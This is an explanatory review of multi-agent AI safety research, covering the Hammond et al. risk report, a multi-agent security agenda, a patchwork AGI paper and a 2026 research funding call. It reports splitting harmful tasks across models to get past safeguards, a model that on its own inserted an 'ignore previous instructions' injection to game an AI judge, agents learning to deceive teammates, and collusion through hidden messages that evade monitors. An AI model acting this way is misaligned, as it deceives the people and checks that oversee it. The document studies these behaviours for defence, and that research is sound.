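The report's section on *commitment and trust* discusses the problem Clifton set out in 2020. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack disabled its leaders. The threat was credible partly because people would have had little chance to stop it. This complicates the report's proposal to keep people in the loop, because a person who can cancel an agent's mistaken commitments can also cancel its sound ones, so other agents will trust it less. A human override also doesn't always help. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to intervene. Reputation may be a safer basis for trust. To support it, Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents, so that an agent can't escape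 its record by changing its name.

The report uses *emergent agency* to mean collective agency, in which a group shows goals or capabilities that no single member has. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no termite could build alone. The report's hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that each only filter content or increase engagement, but together shift users' political views in one direction. It makes sense to say that such a group has a goal if this helps predict what it does. The report calls its discussion speculative and gives no known case among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk. It proposes correspondingly basic research to develop a theory of when such goals appear and ways to measure them. Methods that look for a goal inside one model may miss a goal that only the group has.

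The last factor is *multi-agent security*. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who led that part of the report, has also written a separate agenda on it. Attackers can divide a job among several models. In a study by Jones and colleagues, an attacker gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model without working safeguards. When the task was to write code with security holes, the two models together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

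The report's third experiment tested whether a model would attack an AI overseer without being told to. Hammond and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents in the style of news articles, forum posts and scientific papers. Each mentioned that certain phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and output 1000, can manipulate language models. They then asked the model for film reviews that would get the highest possible score between 0 and 10. About 4 per cent of the reviews contained the attack and got a score of 1000 when the prompt named another language model as the judge, but none did when it named a human. When asked for the lowest score instead, the model adapted the attack and got −1000, although its training had included no examples of this. When the researchers trained it further with the judge's score as the reward, the share of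 reviews containing the attack rose quickly.

A model that has read about a weakness in a judge can evidently exploit it without being asked to, though the experiment doesn't show that models invent such attacks, since this one learned the trick from the documents. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests of whole groups of agents, secure protocols for messages between them, and logs that reveal tampering.

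### Recommendations and implications

Hammond and colleagues sort their recommendations into evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. They recommend that developers test agents together and that researchers check how well these tests match what happens in real use. Rival companies may need to test their agents on each other but don't want to reveal them, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could broker this testing, for example through their AI safety institutes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, treats multi-agent risks as a separate category and cites the report's seven factors.

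Several mitigation methods let agents reward one another for cooperation or influence what others learn. At the time of the report, these had worked only for fairly simple agents in simple environments, and nobody had transferred them to language-model agents in the real world. The report also calls for collaboration with experts in fields such as finance, security, law and the study of evolution, who already understand part of the problem.

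Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. Some researchers think developers can easily prevent this by restricting the systems' communication or training them differently. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether these proposals withstand collusion.

On governance, the report calls for records that show which products depend on the same models, and for tools that identify agents and undo their actions. It predicts that companies will build the parts that make agents more useful, such as communication protocols, but underinvest in monitoring and incident reports, which governments might therefore have to support. Liability is harder to address because a court may find that neither the developer nor the user of an agent failed to take reasonable care, in which case perhaps nobody is liable. If several parties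 are liable, existing law partly addresses the problem through joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the full amount from any one of them.

The ethical problems include small harms that add up. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any result. If ten systems can each change the odds by a factor of up to 1.1, together they can change them by a factor of up to about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Unfairness can add up in a similar way. Suppose four systems each have one place to give to one of two equally deserving people. If all four choose the same person, the other gets nothing, but if they coordinated, they could give each person two places. Hammond and colleagues also worry about inequality between people with strong agents and people with weak ones, especially if paying more gets someone an agent that negotiates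 better.

### Is it enough to align each agent?

The case for a separate field depends heavily on the claim that a group can be unsafe even if every agent is aligned with its principal. An obvious objection is that no separate problem remains if agents are faithful to good principals. Good people don't want their agents to cheat strangers or deplete a shared lake, so an agent that does so anyway has misunderstood its principal, which is an ordinary alignment failure. On this view, researchers should concentrate on aligning individual agents.

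Even good principals can have opposed interests. Suppose two hospitals order a scarce drug through their agents. If both order what they need, each can treat 50 patients. If one orders double as a precaution, it can treat 60 and the other only 30. If both order double, some of the drug ends up in the wrong place and expires, so each can treat only 40. An agent that serves only its own hospital does better by ordering double, whatever the other agent does. So both order double, and the hospitals treat 80 patients in total instead of 100.

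A good hospital presumably cares about the other hospital's patients too. But ordering double gains 10 patients for one hospital and loses 20 for the other, so a faithful agent will hold back only if its hospital gives an outside patient more than half the weight of one of its own. Many decent people favour their own patients, children or clients more strongly than that. The objection works for principals who are nearly impartial, but a principal can be good without being that impartial.

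Part of the disagreement is about the word "alignment". Hammond and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean that an agent acts on its principal's values and preferences. Some writers call an agent aligned if it does what is good. The objection is more plausible in this broader sense, but aligning an agent then includes working out how it should treat other people's agents, which is most of the research the report calls for.

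Shared goals don't remove the problem either. The cars in the driving experiment had no conflict of interest, and neither did the ten agents that jammed a service in the earlier example. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* makes the same point about organisations that control all their agents, where a group of individually safe agents can still be unsafe.

Even capable agents that faithfully serve their hospitals may fail to cooperate. They could agree to order only what they need, since treating 50 patients is better than treating 40. But each hospital has a reason to exaggerate its needs, so each agent would have to check the other's order or rely on someone to punish cheating. Hammond and colleagues argue that such failures come from incentives, so general progress in AI won't remove them by default. This seems right, and it is a good reason to work on verification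 and enforcement as well as alignment.

Alignment would still remove some multi-agent risks. Agents that are faithful to their principals won't collude against them, although they may still collude against customers, as the petrol stations' software apparently did. The argument therefore shows that a separate problem would remain, but not how big it would be, and there was little evidence about its size in early 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, a summary published with the full document, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

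### From groups of agents to whole societies

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, go further into what such failures could do to society. They call the report by Hammond and colleagues the closest study to their own, but find that it lacks a strong focus on systemic risk, meaning the risk of serious damage to a whole system, a large part of it, or things that society values. They also add new risks, including "agent exit" risks.

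Darius and colleagues construct two scenarios rather than run experiments. In the first, agents trade electricity for households, power companies and grid operators. A good forecast leads several agents to buy, and the price rises. Agents that follow trends then buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which leads to more buying. This is much like a stock market bubble, except that a failure in an electricity system can also cause a blackout.

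In the second scenario, agents that handle welfare benefits create a social scoring system that nobody designed. An agent at one public office marks a claimant as high risk, perhaps because of the claimant's neighbourhood. Agents at other offices adopt the mark, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Claimants' own agents learn to withhold information, which makes the claimants look more suspicious. Some people stop applying, and the state concludes that need has fallen and cuts the budget.

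People's agents may eventually withdraw from the system on their behalf. The three failure types of Hammond and colleagues don't capture this very well, because they describe agents that deal badly with one another, whereas this harm comes from agents that stop dealing with the state at all. Each withdrawal may protect one person, but if the state takes silence for a lack of need, many withdrawals will make its understanding of the population less accurate.

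Darius and colleagues also point out that too little communication can be a risk. They cite an experiment in which two agents had to collect items in a simple simulated world without interacting. The agents chased each other instead of splitting up to cover more ground. Restricting what agents can tell one another in order to prevent collusion may therefore cause miscoordination.

The first step of the welfare scenario has a real precedent. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit fraud only in poor neighbourhoods, and living in one could be enough to raise a person's risk score. But SyRI was not a group of interacting agents, and Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses one. They extrapolate the later steps, partly from laboratory studies of how norms spread among agents, and don't claim that the outcome is inevitable.

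Their criticism of the earlier report is only partly fair. Hammond and colleagues do discuss power grids, failures that strike many agents at once, and social processes that work only because people are few and slow. But they say their perspective is mainly technical, and they don't trace any one harm from a group of agents, through a public institution, to the loss of public trust. Researchers could test the institutional step without involving real claimants, for example by checking whether agents from separate offices treat a label copied from one another as independent evidence.

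## Two agendas of 2025: security between agents, and general intelligence spread across networks

Hammond and colleagues treated security as one of seven risk factors and called their discussion of collective agency speculative. Two papers from later in 2025 covered these subjects in much more depth. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) described how interactions between agents create openings for attackers, and how security can fail even when nobody attacks. A team at Google DeepMind considered whether a network of limited agents might be able to do everything a person can before any single model can.

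### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

Suppose a company has an agent that reads staff medical notes to plan shifts. It never shares the notes, but it sends a calendar agent a rota in which one employee has every Tuesday afternoon off for twelve weeks. Anyone who sees the calendar can guess that the employee is having treatment. Neither agent was hacked or broke its rules, which protected the notes but not what could be inferred from the rota. Schroeder de Witt warns that leaks like this can happen in normal operation and are hard to detect, because no agent copies the original data.

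Agents can also learn to undermine one another. In games where some players have secret roles, agents learned to mislead their teammates and betray them at a good moment, although nobody had explicitly trained them to deceive.

Several established fields deal with parts of the problem. Cryptographic methods can let a group of hospitals calculate their average recovery time without showing one another any patient's data. But these methods need a precisely defined calculation, and it is unclear how to apply them to agents that talk freely in ordinary language. Conventional computer security depends on fixed protocols and access rules, while research on AI security has mostly dealt with attacks on a single model. Schroeder de Witt therefore proposes a separate field called "multi-agent security", a term that first appeared at a workshop in 2023.

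The agenda came out in May 2025, and a version revised with many co-authors followed in 2026. It lists ten classes of threat and groups the open questions by type of defence. One question can therefore concern several threats, but each class has at least one question that clearly applies to it.

| Class of threat | What goes wrong | What researchers don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private or false information spreads as agents summarise it and pass it on | How an agent can tell how far to trust information that others have reworked |
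| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate secretly or leak data in messages that look ordinary | How to limit the damage when monitors can't detect the coordination |
| Exploitation | Agents use others' data or computing power without contributing | How to track contributions and penalise free riders |
| Swarm attacks | Many weak agents overwhelm a target or piece together its secrets | How to set limits on a group as well as on each agent |
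| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker splits a harmful task among models with different abilities and safeguards | How to judge a series of actions when the rules permit each one |
| Oversight attacks | Agents deceive or disable the systems that monitor them | Whether monitors that look inside models still work when agents adapt |
| Cascade attacks | One compromised agent spreads a fault through a network | How to isolate agents that need to talk freely to do their work |
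| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents deplete shared resources or threaten one another | Which rules and incentives keep competing agents stable |
| Physical attacks | One compromised robot feeds false positions or images to a whole fleet | How to check agents' commands before devices carry them out |
| Sociotechnical threats | Many agents manipulate people, for example by faking independent agreement | How to test for manipulation that builds up slowly across many agents |

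Cascades can be fast. If each infected agent passes a malicious message to one new agent every round, the number of infected agents doubles each round and grows from one to a million in 20 rounds. Schroeder de Witt cites a study in which Peigné and colleagues tested a possible defence in a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents, where a malicious instruction spreading among them could cause an explosion. With no defence, 76.7 per cent of runs ended without an explosion. This rose to 90 per cent when the researchers gave the agents an invented memory of having refused such an instruction and warned the others. The agents still accepted about 87 per cent of unusual but harmless requests, the same share as before. These results are encouraging, but an explosion in one run out of ten is far too many for a real laboratory.

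After an attack, someone has to work out which agents were responsible. One method is to ask how the outcome would have changed without a particular agent. But if two agents leak the same password, removing either one changes nothing, so both look innocent. A fairer method averages each agent's effect over all possible groups of agents, and would blame the two equally. Schroeder de Witt's more basic objection is that both methods assume agents take part honestly. A malicious agent can disguise what it contributed, which adds to the liability problem that Hammond and colleagues described.

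### Efficient messages and readable ones

Language model agents usually write to one another in ordinary language, which lets people check what they are doing. Schroeder de Witt considers readable, structured messages critical where mistakes have serious consequences. But ordinary language is a slow way for two models to exchange information. To write a word, a model reduces a large set of internal numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 items, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. By comparison, 4,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each, for example, can hold up to 64,000 bits, although much of that may be useless to the receiver.

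Researchers have already built single models that feed such internal states back into their own reasoning without first turning them into words. The agenda leaves open whether separate agents could exchange internal states in the same way. If they could, they might cooperate better, but people couldn't read their messages and would be much more likely to miss collusion. The failures Reid and colleagues examine also include communication that drifts beyond what people can understand.

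Readable messages don't guarantee safety either, because a text that looks innocent might carry a second meaning. One proposed defence is to have a model reword every message to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Schroeder de Witt reports a test of this on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The agents made ten attempts at each of five simple programs. With their original messages, they succeeded fully in 15 of the 50 attempts and failed in 16. With reworded messages, they succeeded in only 4 and failed in 30. A version of the defence that took account of the context did no better, with 3 successes and 33 failures. The sample is small, but this is a large drop in performance for a defence that some hidden channels survived.

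Schroeder de Witt concludes that some coordination between agents may be impossible to detect, so designers should also limit how much harm it can do. For example, if ten purchasing agents can each spend no more than $100 a day, together they can't waste more than $1,000 a day, even if nobody can read their messages. But such limits also restrict useful work, and they are easier to set for money than for influence over people.

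Incentives are also a problem. An owner who insists on readable messages gets slower agents, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else on the network. The agenda describes security in general as a public good of this kind, so owners will tend to spend too little on it. If unreadable messages turn out to be much cheaper, voluntary promises to avoid them probably won't last, and a rule would have to bind everyone.

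### How realistic the threats are

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that these risks matter yet. In many of the agenda's examples, researchers set up the attack themselves, and a criminal who can steal a password has little reason to organise a swarm of colluding agents. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still described agents as beginning to interact across organisations.

Schroeder de Witt largely accepts the premise. The agenda takes an "anticipatory posture", deliberately including threats that interaction makes possible but that attackers have not yet widely exploited. This is a reasonable basis for research if, as Dafoe and colleagues argued, protocols are hard to change later. The agenda is less helpful to a company deciding which of the ten threats to deal with first, because it doesn't rank them by likelihood.

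The doubt is also much stronger for some threats than for others. Security researchers have found flaws in widely used software that connects agents to tools, including one in an Anthropic component that let agents get out of the area they were supposed to stay in. Undetectable collusion has so far been shown mostly in theory and in the laboratory. Coordination among agents became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

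### The patchwork hypothesis

An attacker may split a task among several models because none of them can or will do all of it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents with limited skills that can together do what none of them can do alone. Most methods for making AGI safe assume that one institution will develop it as a single system, which the institution can then test and correct.

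Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. A report on one company is far from general intelligence, but a network might take on more and more kinds of task until it can do almost everything people can. Eric Drexler proposed a similar idea in 2019, arguing that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many specialised services than from one system.

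The hypothesis depends on agents having different strengths. In late 2025, models could reason at PhD level about some hard problems and still make mistakes on easy ones. Agents also differ in the tools they can use and in the software around the model, which often makes an agent better at one kind of work and worse at others. They then need shared protocols to find one another and pass on work, such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025.

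Connecting an agent to the network also has to be easy. If every connection takes weeks of engineering, the network stays sparse and any general intelligence comes later. But the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if connecting an agent takes almost no work.

Businesses would also have a financial reason to create such a network, even if they weren't trying to build AGI. Suppose the best model can do 1,000 tasks at $10 each, and specialised agents can do 900 of them at $1 each. Using the best model for everything costs $10,000. Giving those 900 tasks to the specialised agents and the other 100 to the best model costs $1,900.

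Tomašev and colleagues think the network could gain general intelligence gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for deciding which agent does what. The network might not need such a program if agents can buy skills from one another. People could also be part of the network. If agents set the goals and hire people only for physical work or narrow expert tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

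A network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. Unlike a single model, which its developer can test, a network of agents with many owners has no release date and no one responsible for testing it. The paper therefore suggests looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information. It does not specify how many kinds of task a group would have to master to count as generally intelligent, and it allows that there may be no clear point at which this happens.

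### A market with rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: the design of the market where agents deal with one another, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. One layer should catch what another misses, but Tomašev and colleagues expect robust protection only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer independently misses one failure in ten, all four together miss only one in 10,000, but if they all miss the same failures, one in ten still gets through. Independence may be hard to achieve, because several layers use AI systems as judges or monitors, and these may run on the same few models as the agents they check.

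Most of the unusual ideas are in the first layer. Agents would trade in a sandbox, a controlled market with guarded connections to the outside world. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already explained why in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They distinguished agent economies by whether someone planned them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside and outside affect each other. They expected an unplanned, highly permeable economy to emerge by default. A crash among agents, like the flash crash of 2010, could then spread to the ordinary economy.

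One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Agents could also use this currency to settle conflicts between their users. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One agent lets the other have the booking in return for a payment, and can later spend that payment on something that matters more to its user.

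A completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could never book a real room, but every connection that makes the market useful can also let harm out. No company can decide alone how permeable the market should be, since that depends on what everyone else's agents do.

Inside the sandbox, prices would encourage agents to behave well. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging a high fee for a submission that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for new information that others can verify. They also suggest a small tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. At a tenth of a cent each, ten offers would cost one cent and a million would cost $1,000. The tax could also discourage useful exchanges, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge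 that it has downsides.

Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and would deposit money before taking on a risky job. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it acted maliciously or negligently. The deposits might have to be large. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, overseers catch one cheat in five, and a cheat who gets caught loses both the gain and the deposit. Cheating is then profitable on average if the deposit is less than $4,000. Honest owners who couldn't spare that much would have to stay out of the market.

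Competition could also make agents less safe. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones if buyers can't tell them apart. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more. But buyers have reason to pay more for a certified agent only if the certificate is accurate, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that the risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance.

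If activity became dangerously fast or unstable, automatic circuit breakers would raise transaction costs, slow down particular agents or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. Barriers between parts of the market would, for example, stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that has access to data.

### Standards, monitoring and law

The second layer would set standards that each agent has to meet before it enters the market. The agent would have to resist manipulation, follow its principal's wishes, keep records that others can audit, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Critch and Krueger asked in 2020 how to shut down a group of agents safely. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may have handed parts of its task to other agents, so overseers would have to track and stop those parts too, and be able to restart them safely after a false alarm.

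The third layer is monitoring. Software would follow transactions as they happen, since people are too slow, and independent human overseers would have the power to intervene. Testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as single ones, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct what went wrong. Monitors would also look for an emerging AGI by mapping which agents work together. Existing methods for finding such groups come from the study of human social networks. Agents are harder to map because their owners can delete, copy and restart them, and because agents can create more agents.

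The fourth layer is law and other outside institutions. A court can hold a company liable without deciding which employee caused the harm, and Tomašev and colleagues think the law could treat a group of agents similarly. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse those without enough safeguards. Regulators would stop any one group from gaining too much power or computing capacity, and governments would agree on common standards so that unsafe agents couldn't simply move abroad. These measures require central infrastructure, such as a directory of identities, and anyone who took control of it could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others.

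The paper contains no experiments, so the framework as a whole is a proposal. Some parts have precedents. Financial markets use circuit breakers, insurers set premiums by risk, and developers already test single models for resistance to attack. But Tomašev and colleagues don't show that any of these measures would work in a large market of AI agents, and they acknowledge that many are not fully developed. Detecting an emerging AGI has the least prior work to build on. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later design for an economy of agents, still lists such detection as future work, along with checks on whether a group of agents is aligned as a whole. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the joint call and drew on the 2025 framework, tools to predict and measure sudden changes in groups of agents are still lacking.

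Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. Schroeder de Witt gives a reason to doubt this. If agents can coordinate through messages that look innocent or that nobody can read, a complete record of their transactions may not reveal what they have agreed.

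### If a single model gets there first

The most serious doubt about the patchwork hypothesis is that one model may become general before any network does. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only programming tasks that take a person less than three hours. But Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that agents' abilities had been improving rapidly since late 2024, above all in programming, citing measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A single model with fewer gaps in its abilities has less need of specialists to fill them.

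Tomašev and colleagues give an economic answer. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, and even if it became much cheaper, businesses would keep using many agents because specialised ones might still cost slightly less. That is plausible, but it only explains why a network would exist. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the best model could do all of them alone, and the network only saved money. A patchwork can reach general intelligence first only if a group can do important tasks that its best member can't. A group has some advantages that a better model wouldn't remove, because its members can work at the same time and may have access to different data and tools. Experiments are needed to find out how much these advantages add to what the group can do.

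Tomašev and colleagues also argue that research on aligning groups of agents is crucial however AGI arrives. Several AGIs would still deal with one another, directly or through their users, so rules on identity, liability and shutdown would still be useful. This is the stronger answer, though it concedes part of the original argument. If each agent already had general intelligence, there would be less reason to search the network for it, and developers could test for it in one model. The agents might then all be copies of that model. Tomašev and colleagues think copies may be less likely to work against each other, but copies also share the same flaws, and testing one would not show how thousands of them behave together.

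## The ten-million-dollar research call of June 2026

The agendas of 2018 to 2025 set out questions but offered no research funding. On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, jointly offered up to $10 million for research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. The main question is how to ensure safety in a world where many different parties build and deploy millions of interacting agents.

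### What the funders will and won't pay for

The funders expect market forces to solve some of the problems of multi-principal systems but not others. They don't say exactly which, and applicants have to argue that the market won't solve the problem they propose to study. Under the selection criteria from Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, a project should address a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes a commercial solution unlikely.

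One cause of such a gap is the incentive problem that Schroeder de Witt described, in which an owner who pays for safety gets only part of the benefit. Companies will still work on some problems of this kind. The operator of a shared service, for example, loses customers when the service jams. The gap is probably wider where nobody operates the whole system, or where the harm falls on outsiders, as with price fixing.

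Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Both kinds can last one to two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants, or 33 grants of $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August 2026. The funders promised decisions in autumn 2026 but don't appear to have announced any awards by early December.

The funders won't support commercial products, policy work with no technical element, or research on the safety of single agents. They also exclude solutions that need one party to govern all the agents. Schmidt Sciences acknowledges that most of today's multi-agent systems have such a party, so the call is for work on systems that are only beginning to appear.

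The funders seem to share some of Critch and Krueger's worry about cooperation among machines, because they won't pay for work that mainly makes agents better at cooperating and has no clear safety purpose. They also reject "toy systems", such as repeated games with a few fixed moves, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents that use language, tools and memory. Clifton reasoned largely with games of this kind, as did Dafoe and colleagues. The call also excludes unequal access to strong agents, a concern of Hammond and colleagues.

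### Why testbeds come first

The funders divide the research into four clusters: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight. They expect work in the later clusters to build on the earlier ones, and they particularly stress testbeds because progress elsewhere is hard to measure without them. If one team tests a method for detecting collusion in a simulated car market and another tests a rival method in a simulated office, nobody can tell which method is better.

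The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and workflows across several organisations as examples of testbeds. The funders also call them sandboxes, a word that Tomašev and colleagues use for a guarded market in which agents do real business.

A good testbed should hold a realistic number of agents, and those agents should behave like the most capable ones in use. Both requirements draw on the same budget. Suppose an agent built on a leading model costs $1 an hour to run. Running 1,000 agents for 50 hours then costs $50,000, and 30 such runs cost $1.5 million, more than the largest grant. If a small model costs a fiftieth as much, the same experiment costs $30,000.

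One concrete question in this cluster is therefore whether small models can stand in for large ones in simulations. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, but even a close imitation may be misleading in a group. In the earlier example of the retry storm, each agent sends up to 15 requests a minute when replies are late, and the service can handle 100. Seven agents can send 105 and keep the service jammed. If each imitation stopped at 14, seven of them would send at most 98, so the service would always recover and the simulation would not show the danger.

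Checking the imitation in a small group might not reveal the problem. Five of the original agents send at most 75 requests a minute and five imitations send at most 70. The service recovers in both cases, so the imitation looks faithful. Researchers would have to compare the two in groups large enough for the difference to matter, which is the expense they wanted to avoid. They could save money by using the small model to search for dangerous situations and then rerunning the most worrying ones with the real agents. This would catch false alarms but miss any danger that the small model never produces.

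### When a simulation's result holds outside it

Even a simulation that uses only real agents can wrongly predict what would happen in the real world, because the agents' surroundings are simulated. The service in the retry storm stays jammed only if it can't tell repeated requests from new ones. If the real service can recognise and discard repeats with almost no work, it has to handle only the 80 new requests that ten agents send each minute, and the jam clears. A researcher who left this detail out of the simulation would wrongly predict that the real service would stay jammed.

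The funders want a testbed's designers to work out the conditions under which people should and shouldn't trust its results. They don't expect any testbed to be right about everything. For the retry storm, a useful statement of those conditions would give the service's capacity, the agents' retry limit and how the service handles repeated requests. An engineer could then check whether a real system meets them.

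Another question is how to use records from real deployments to build and check a testbed. Researchers might build a simulated market from six months of real trades and see how well it predicts the seventh month. This is a sensible test, but it is weakest for rare failures, which matter most. No service freezes on an ordinary day, so a simulation can match that day's traffic perfectly and still have the wrong retry limit. Records of rare failures would be much more informative, but there are few of them, and in a multi-principal system each owner holds only part of the record and may not want to share it.

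A match with past data can also go out of date, because the grants last up to two years and developers may replace the models in a study before it ends. This is an argument for funding reusable testbeds, where researchers can repeat an experiment with new agents. The funders also want common ways to record what many agents do and to connect testbeds.

### Too many groups to test

Even with a perfect testbed, researchers could never run every combination of agents. Twenty kinds of agent, differing in their model, tools or instructions, would form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five.

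Researchers need to run each group many times, because agents act partly at random. If a group fails in 1 per cent of runs, they need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Size of group | Different groups from 20 kinds | Runs needed at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 57,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 342,000 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 4,651,200 |

Even at $1 a run, testing the groups of five would use nearly half of the joint call's money. The table assumes that all the agents in a group are of different kinds. If a group can include several copies of one kind, the number of possible groups of five rises to 42,504. Leaving out copies would be a mistake, since all ten agents in the retry storm were identical. Each new model a company releases also adds at least one kind of agent, and a 21st kind would add 4,845 groups of five different agents. These counts don't include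 variations in the task or in which agents can talk to each other.

A group of agents can behave differently from its pairs. In the example, seven agents can jam the shared service but two can't, so 190 tests of pairs would not be enough. This helps explain why the funders won't pay for methods for making agents more cooperative if researchers evaluate them only on single agents or pairs.

Nobody can test every group of agents, so a central aim of the second cluster, the science of agent networks, is to predict a group's behaviour from a limited number of tests. One of its questions is how a group's abilities and stability change with its size, the variety of its members and the pattern of connections between them. The funders are especially interested in *phase transitions*, sudden changes in a group's behaviour after a small change in its make-up. In the retry storm, one occurs between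 six and seven agents, and simple division is enough to predict it (100 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7). The funders want models that can make similar predictions for agents that negotiate, use tools and remember earlier dealings.

The cluster also includes the question of how to define collective agency so that researchers can detect it. According to Schmidt Sciences, some existing definitions require far too many observations and interventions, and others depend on abstractions that are hard to apply to real systems. For example, suppose researchers suspect 20 moderation bots, like those that Hammond and colleagues imagined, of pursuing a political goal together. They might remove some of the bots and see whether the rest find another way to shift users' opinions in the same direction, but there are more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of bots they could remove. A usable definition would have to let researchers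 identify the few experiments worth running.

### Identity, promises and oversight

The third cluster covers agent infrastructure, the shared systems through which agents identify, pay and make agreements with one another. The funders believe new protocols, including Google's Agent2Agent, tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security. They also think these protocols are becoming too entrenched for a safer rival to replace them easily, since each new user gives others more reason to join. So they want researchers to attack and strengthen the existing systems rather than design new ones.

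One question is what an agent's identity should mean when its owner can copy it. Suppose an agent has done 1,000 jobs well and its owner makes 100 copies. If every copy inherits the agent's good reputation, the owner can secretly change one and use it to cheat a customer. But starting every copy without a reputation would let an agent with a bad record escape it by copying itself. The unique identifiers that Hammond and colleagues proposed don't determine which copies a record belongs to. The funders want procedures for updating and withdrawing identities that still work after someone has copied, modified or merged the agents.

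The cluster also covers Clifton's problem of how an agent can make a credible promise when no court or other third party will enforce it. The agent could hand the decision to a much simpler program. The other side can read a ten-line program and be sure what it will do, which nobody can do with a large language model. Two agents that want to divide $100 could each appoint a program that accepts $50 if, and only if, the other side's program does the same, and neither program could be persuaded to change its terms.

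The same method would also work for threats, so the funders ask for features that limit the damage. These include promises that depend on each other, narrow limits on what the simpler program may decide, and a way to cancel its authority that others can verify. The last has the same trade-off as the human overrides Hammond and colleagues discussed, because others can rely less on a promise if its maker can cancel it.

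The fourth cluster, oversight, covers detecting and stopping harmful behaviour in groups of agents that are already in use. One question is how to trace a group's failure to particular agents or instructions when many agents have handled a task. Another is whether automatic pauses or limits on how fast agents may act can stabilise an unstable network. The methods have to work when nobody can see or control the whole network, so a tool that requires full access to every agent's records wouldn't be enough.

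### ARIA's larger programme

ARIA also runs a much larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, with a budget of nearly £50 million. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026) by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, begins with the cost of making agreements. People have to find a partner, negotiate terms and make sure that everyone keeps to them. Two pence worth of pollution isn't worth a contract, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or lets residents breathe the fumes. If agents could make such agreements almost for free, a delivery van's agent could pay the residents' agents a small fee each time it used the street.

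Agents might also make agreements that people can't make today. Someone who shows a lender their financial history has to trust the lender to delete it. Obadia and Greco want the lender's agent to be able to prove that it has kept nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. The proof would come from cryptography or specially secured hardware.

Obadia and Greco argue that to represent people well, agents need to be aligned with their users' wishes, intelligent, and able to coordinate with others. The industry is already working on alignment and intelligence, so ARIA concentrates on coordination, and they think it can begin this work even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for some tools. A proof that a supplier has enough money in the bank is valid whether or not the supplier's agent is honest. But a secure contract doesn't help a user whose agent has misunderstood what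 the user wants, and may make the mistake harder to undo.

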